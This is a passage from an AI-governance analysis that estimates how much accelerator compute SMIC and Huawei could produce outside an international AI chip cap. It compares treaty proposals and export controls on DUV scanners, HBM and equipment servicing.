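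Epoch AI's longer-term scenarios show how much memory it would take to make wafers scarce. The table converts each scenario to SMIC wafers. It assumes a 49% die yield (30% for the 910C), an 80% packaging yield and no improvement in chip design beyond the denser N+4 process in 2030.

| Scenario | Huawei's output (H100e) | SMIC wafers per month for Ascends |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all memory sources | 0.88 million | 6,900 |
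| 2028, Chinese HBM only | about 1 million | 5,900 |
| 2028, with smuggled HBM at ten times the Chinese supply | about 11 million | 65,000 |
| 2030, optimistic growth in Chinese HBM | 12–18 million | 59,000–89,000 |

If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, SMIC would need no more wafers for Ascends in 2028 than in 2026, so memory would probably still limit production. The smuggling scenario, which Epoch AI itself calls implausible, and the optimistic scenario for 2030 would each take most of the 80,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis forecasts for all of SMIC's advanced chips in 2027. In either scenario, SMIC's yield would directly affect how many accelerators Huawei could finish.

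Huawei could reach that point with less memory by putting more logic beside each stack. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's 2026 chips have 2.7 times as much computing power per GB of memory as Huawei's, and expects the gap to grow to about nine times by 2028. If Huawei also raised its computing power per GB, the same supply of HBM would support more computing power, but each package would use more SMIC wafer area.

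## How much a production cap would lose to these fabs

A cap on AI chip production leaks when fabs outside it go on making AI chips. The leak is the computing power of those chips, and it depends on memory as well as logic wafers:

*leakage = the smaller of (uncovered AI wafers × compute per wafer) and (chips that available memory can complete × performance per chip)*

At Huawei's 2026 output, a production cap would miss about 0.9 million H100-equivalents a year from SMIC's 7 nm-class fabs. If memory were plentiful, it could miss between 4 and 13 million a year.

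### Four cases

These cases are calculations from stated assumptions, not forecasts. In the memory-limited case, Huawei makes the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026, totaling 0.88 million H100e. That takes only about 6,900 SMIC wafers a month.

The other cases assume ample memory and leave out packaging losses. Suppose SMIC devotes 20,000 wafers a month to Ascend 950s, the most that Patel and colleagues think Ascends would need. At a 49% die yield, each wafer provides 17.7 H100e, so the cap would lose 4.2 million H100e a year to 240,000 wafers. If SMIC instead used all 60,000 wafers a month of advanced capacity that Patel and colleagues forecast for 2026, the cap would lose 12.7 million H100e a year, but SMIC would have no advanced capacity left for phone chips.

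The last case returns to 20,000 wafers a month, but with 910C dies at the 12.5% yield that IFP assumes. Each wafer then provides just under 4 H100e, and the leak is 0.95 million H100e, less than a quarter of the figure for the 950. Raising the 910C's yield to 30% would multiply the leak by 2.4, and switching to the 950's smaller dies at the same defect density would multiply it by a further 1.9.

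The last three columns of the table give each leak as a percentage of caps set at 100%, 50% and 10% of the 23 million H100e that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026.

| Case | Leak (million H100e a year) | Cap of 23 million | Cap of 11.5 million | Cap of 2.3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-limited, as in 2026 | 0.88 | 4% | 8% | 38% |
| 20,000 wafers a month, 950 at 49% yield | 4.2 | 18% | 37% | 185% |
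| 60,000 wafers a month, 950 at 49% yield | 12.7 | 55% | 111% | 554% |
| 20,000 wafers a month, 910C at 12.5% yield | 0.95 | 4% | 8% | 41% |

With a packaging yield of 80%, the last three leaks fall to 3.4, 10.2 and 0.76 million. The memory-limited figure doesn't change because it already counts only finished chips.

A worldwide cap at the same percentages would be larger than a cap on Nvidia alone, so the leak would be a smaller share of it. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia uses 52% of the world's HBM in 2026. If computing power were proportional to HBM use, every percentage in the table would roughly halve. But the leak could also be larger, because the memory-limited case counts only Huawei. IFP cites an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that other Chinese designers together make half as many chips as Huawei. If their chips were about as fast as Huawei's, the leak would be 1.3 million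 H100e.

The accelerators in the two larger leaks would need far more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) than China now makes. At 20,000 wafers a month, SMIC would supply dies for 8.4 million Ascend 950s a year. At four HBM stacks each, these would need about 34 million stacks, roughly 30 times the Chinese supply that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei in 2026. At 60,000 wafers a month, they would need about 100 million stacks.

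### Why the level of the cap matters

A leak of 0.88 million H100e is only about 4% of a cap of 23 million, but more than a third of a cap of 2.3 million. The SMIC fabs would make the same number of chips in both cases, and their share is larger under the tighter cap only because it allows fewer chips elsewhere.

The cap would also be less effective if Huawei's output rose. Without a cap, Nvidia and Huawei would together make about 23.9 million H100e in 2026. Holding Nvidia to 2.3 million would cut that total by 87% if Huawei's output stayed the same, by 73% if it rose to 4.2 million, and by only 37% if it rose to 12.7 million.

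Smuggling is different because its volume depends partly on how many chips there are to smuggle. In one of IFP's scenarios, China smuggles 4% of the chips that American companies make. That share of Nvidia's 2026 output is 0.92 million H100e, slightly more than Huawei's total production. Under a cap of 2.3 million, it would be 0.09 million. A tight cap therefore makes fabs outside the cap a larger problem relative to smuggling, unless the shortage raises the smuggled share.

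The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues doesn't give a number for its production limit, but the limit is meant mainly to let countries replace old chips, so it can be roughly estimated. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If each were as fast as an H100 and lasted four years, replacing them would take about 5 million H100e a year. The memory-limited leak would be 17% of that, and the leak from 20,000 wafers a month would be 84%.

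Percentages may be the wrong measure for a treaty that aims to prevent particular training runs. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. Their draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit they calculate 16 H100s would take two years to reach running FP8 at half their peak speed. Under the same assumptions, 8,800 H100e, equal to 1% of Huawei's 2026 output or the Ascend 950s from about 500 wafers, would reach it in about 32 hours.

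Huawei's weaker software would slow the run, but even at a tenth of the assumed speed, the run would take only two weeks. By this standard, every case in the table is a serious leak. A cap meant only to slow the growth of the world's computing power could still work despite the smallest of these leaks.

### How the counting unit distorts the leak

If negotiators counted wafers or packages instead of computing power, SMIC's fabs would look much more important than they are. A wafer of B300s provides 2.7 times as much FP8 compute as a wafer of Ascend 950s, and a wafer of Rubins provides 10.5 times as much. Treating the wafers as equal would overstate how much compute a cap would lose to SMIC by those ratios. The error is larger for packages, because a Rubin is 17.5 times as fast as a 950.

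The actual comparison depends on which chips Nvidia makes. Epoch AI expects it to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, mainly B300s and Rubins, which both have two large dies. At a 70% yield, a wafer supplies enough dies for 21 of these chips, so Nvidia would need about 280,000 wafers. The table shows Huawei's output as a percentage of Nvidia's by each measure. Conversions between wafers and chips ignore packaging losses.

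| Case | Computing power | Wafers | Packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-limited, as in 2026 | 4% | 24% | 25% |
| 20,000 wafers a month, 950 at 49% yield | 18% | 85% | 142% |
| 60,000 wafers a month, 950 at 49% yield | 55% | 256% | 427% |

In the 20,000-wafer case, a count of packages would show Huawei outproducing Nvidia, when it had less than a fifth of Nvidia's computing power.

The distortion would also give China good reason to reject a wafer quota. A quota of 100,000 wafers a year would yield about 1.8 million H100e in a country whose fabs make Ascend 950s and 18.6 million in one whose fabs make Rubins. If countries could trade quotas, each wafer of production moved from SMIC to TSMC would yield about ten times as much computing power without breaching the cap.

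A cap measured in computing power avoids most of this, but the unit needs to be defined carefully. Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent as either 989 TFLOP/s in FP16 or a total processing performance of 15,824. The Ascend 950 is about 0.5 H100-equivalents under both definitions, while Rubin is 4.0 under the FP16 definition and 8.8 under the other. The 950's output relative to Rubin's is therefore more than twice as large under the FP16 definition as under the other.

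Inspectors would also have to check the speeds that designers claim. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, US rules adopted in January 2026 already require chipmakers to let an outside laboratory confirm that chips don't exceed their reported performance. China would have to agree to the same testing for Ascends.

### Which fabs the proposals would cover

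None of the main proposals would exempt SMIC if China took part. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, define an advanced chip as one made on a 28 nm process or newer, with AI chips as a subset. That definition covers N+2 and N+3, the 7 nm line that Hua Hong is preparing, and even SMIC's 14 nm production, whether or not the fab has EUV machines.

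The proposed monitoring would begin at fabrication and continue through testing, packaging and assembly. It would also cover HBM, so inspectors would visit memory makers such as CXMT as well as SMIC. An annex, not yet written, would define which plants count as AI chip production facilities.

Two of the draft's practical suggestions fit SMIC less well. Scher and colleagues name EUV machines as a key input to monitor, but SMIC prints with DUV, so tracking EUV machines would reveal nothing about its fabs. They also expect inspectors to tell AI chips from phone chips by their large amounts of HBM and specialised arithmetic circuits, but the Ascend 950PR may not use HBM. Inspectors would then have to rely on the circuits, which means examining the die or its design files.

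*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, another draft, covers any powerful chip that someone could use to build an AI system above a set danger threshold, and it doesn't name any processes. The wording would still apply if SMIC renamed a process or Huawei changed the memory in its chips, but the parties would have to agree on what each chip could do.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that the United States, China and any other country that hosts advanced chip manufacturing negotiate the agreement. Members would restrict exports of high-end hardware to countries that stayed out.

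Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China place auditors in each other's chip factories to check that new chips go to licensed data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the aim is for the United States to be confident about at least 98.5% of China's chips. The remaining 1.5% of Huawei's 2026 output would be about 13,000 H100e, compared with the full 880,000 if the fabs were outside the agreement.

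Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six would track chip production, but only three list fab inspections and two include export controls on fab equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking the equipment as well as the chips would help as smaller amounts of computing power become dangerous, because building a covert fab would then become feasible.

Taiwan complicates any of these plans because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China doesn't recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its arrangement for nuclear safeguards, in which Taiwan accepts international inspections without being a party to the treaty. An agreement that covered SMIC without settling Taiwan's position would leave out the more important fabs.

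If China refused to join an agreement, the rest of the world would have less leverage over it than over most countries. MIRI argues that an agreement can work without every country joining if its members control advanced chips, fabs and cloud access. This is persuasive for countries that must import their chips, but less so for China, which could keep making Ascends. The members would still control some of the machines and memory China needs to make them.

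### Reasons to expect a small leak

Low compute per wafer is the first obstacle to SMIC replacing the compute a cap would remove. A 50% cut in Nvidia's 2026 output would remove 11.5 million H100e. At 17.7 H100e per wafer, SMIC would need 54,000 wafers a month to replace that, and 97,000 a month to make up for a 90% cut. Nikkei reported that China's target for all advanced chips is 100,000 wafers a month, which is close to what the 90% cut would require.

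McGuire reaches a similar conclusion from chip counts. He calculates that even if Huawei raised its production a hundredfold by 2027, which he considers virtually impossible, it would have less than half of Nvidia's computing power that year. The 60,000-wafer case puts Huawei higher, at 55% of Nvidia's output, because it uses Nvidia's 2026 output, which is lower. That case still requires 25 million Ascends a year, about 60 times McGuire's median estimate for 2025.

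Memory makes rapid growth even less likely. Epoch AI estimates about 1 million H100e in 2028 with Chinese HBM alone. If that is right, the leak would barely grow in the first two years of a cap, whatever SMIC did with its wafers.

Ascends also use more electricity for the same computing. IFP calculates that Huawei's 384-chip CloudMatrix system uses 2.5 times as much as Nvidia's best Blackwell servers. China generates several times as much electricity as the United States, so this is unlikely to stop it from running the chips. But the extra power use raises their cost and could make hidden data centres easier to find. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect sites that draw more than 10 MW, enough for about 10,000 H100s. A site filled with less efficient chips would reach 10 MW with less computing power.

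### Reasons to expect a large leak

Those comparisons are based on today's market, which a cap would change. With fewer Nvidia chips for sale, buyers outside the cap would have a reason to accept the Ascend chips they now avoid. McGuire reports that American cloud companies spend about seven times as much on AI data centres as Chinese ones, so even a small shift in global spending could be large for Huawei.

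Huawei already sells everything it can make, so extra demand wouldn't raise output right away. It would raise prices and profits, leaving more money for new fabs and memory plants. The Chinese government is already creating demand for domestic chips. IFP notes that regulators barred purchases of two Nvidia chips designed for China, ostensibly to promote domestic ones. Patel and colleagues report that SiCarrier, Huawei's toolmaking company, has raised $2.8 billion. If China stayed out of a cap, the case for subsidizing fabs would be stronger, since each new fab would give it a larger share of a limited world supply.

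Yields would probably improve as SMIC made more AI chips. If the yield on the 950's dies rose from 49% to 81%, each wafer would provide 29.1 H100e, and the leak from 20,000 wafers a month would grow from 4.2 million to 7.0 million H100e a year. SMIC wouldn't need more machines, and satellite images of its fabs wouldn't show the increase.

A cap's most important effect would be to stop Nvidia from pulling further ahead. Forecasts that Huawei's share will shrink depend on Nvidia's growth. In McGuire's aggressive case, Huawei makes 4 million Ascend 950s in 2027 and still falls to 2% of Nvidia's computing power. The same chips would equal 9% of a cap fixed at 23 million H100e. Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory gives Huawei 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That would be 52% to 78% of the same cap, or five to eight times a cap of 2.3 million.

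Freezing the frontier would also give Huawei time to catch up in chip design. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, but this forecast assumes Nvidia keeps improving. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds little evidence that performance gaps created by export controls last long. The twofold density gap between TSMC's newest processes and SMIC's is a partial counterexample, but Huawei could copy some of Nvidia's design improvements despite it.

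Even if the amount of compute escaping the cap stayed constant, better algorithms would make it more dangerous each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold annually. At that rate, 0.88 million H100e could do as much after two years as 7.9 million can now. Their draft agreement restricts AI research partly for this reason, but it wouldn't bind a country that hadn't joined.

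The arguments for a small leak are stronger for the next two years, because memory plants and fabs take time to build. After that, the arguments for a large leak get stronger, especially if the cap is tight and lasts for a decade or more. Scher and colleagues think a halt may need to last that long.

### Which inputs to control

To limit accelerator production outside the cap without China's cooperation, other countries could restrict DUV scanners, HBM and the servicing of chipmaking machines already in China.

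IFP recommends barring all exports of immersion DUV scanners to China. A ban would slow expansion, particularly at Hua Hong and the fabs linked to Huawei. But it would probably come too late to prevent any of the four cases, because SMIC already had enough scanners for 85,000 wafers a month by the end of 2024, according to CSIS's sources.

The timing of a ban would matter too. Patel and colleagues say that Japan and the Netherlands often follow American controls six months late or not at all, which gives Chinese companies time to order years' worth of machines. They also favour controls on subsystems, such as the vacuum parts that toolmakers need. These controls would slow China's own equipment makers, but they do not cover Swiss suppliers.

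*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* also lists blank silicon wafers as a material that countries could restrict. Even 60,000 wafers a month is only about an eighth of what SMIC can process, so a shortage would mostly affect its older and simpler chips. If SMIC gave AI chips priority, the shortage might not reduce the AI chip production that escapes the cap at all.

Controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) act faster, because they limit finished chips directly. About 380,000 of Huawei's 880,000 H100e in 2026 depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM. The stockpile is already in China, so better enforcement could stop only the smuggled part. The equipment for making HBM matters more for the size of a future leak. Patel and colleagues write that CXMT can still buy leading Japanese tools for drilling and filling the vertical connections in a stack, and that it was not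 on the US Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies. Controls on those tools could keep Huawei near the memory-limited case for longer.

Huawei could get around controls on HBM by putting more logic beside each stack, or by making more chips with the slower, phone-type memory that the 950PR seems to use. Controlling that memory too would disrupt a much larger trade.

**Servicing.** Scanners and etching machines need spare parts, software and visits from the manufacturer's engineers. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that gaps in the rules on servicing and verification let Chinese fabs maintain restricted tools. Of the three measures, only closing those gaps could shrink SMIC's existing capacity, and it could reduce yield as well as the number of wafers.

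If the loss of servicing cut the 20,000 wafers a month by a fifth and lowered the 950's die yield from 49% to 38%, the leak would fall from 4.2 to 2.6 million H100e. These numbers are only illustrative, since little public evidence exists on how long SMIC could keep the machines running with its own engineers and parts taken from idle ones. In the memory-limited case, the same losses might not reduce the leak, because SMIC could move wafers from phone chips to Ascends.

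If China joined the draft treaty, sales of chipmaking machines between members would need the consent of both the United States and China. Washington could then block new scanners for SMIC, and Beijing could block new machines for American fabs. If both sides' capacity were frozen, the gap in computing power would depend on chip design and yield, and SMIC has more room to improve its yield than TSMC.
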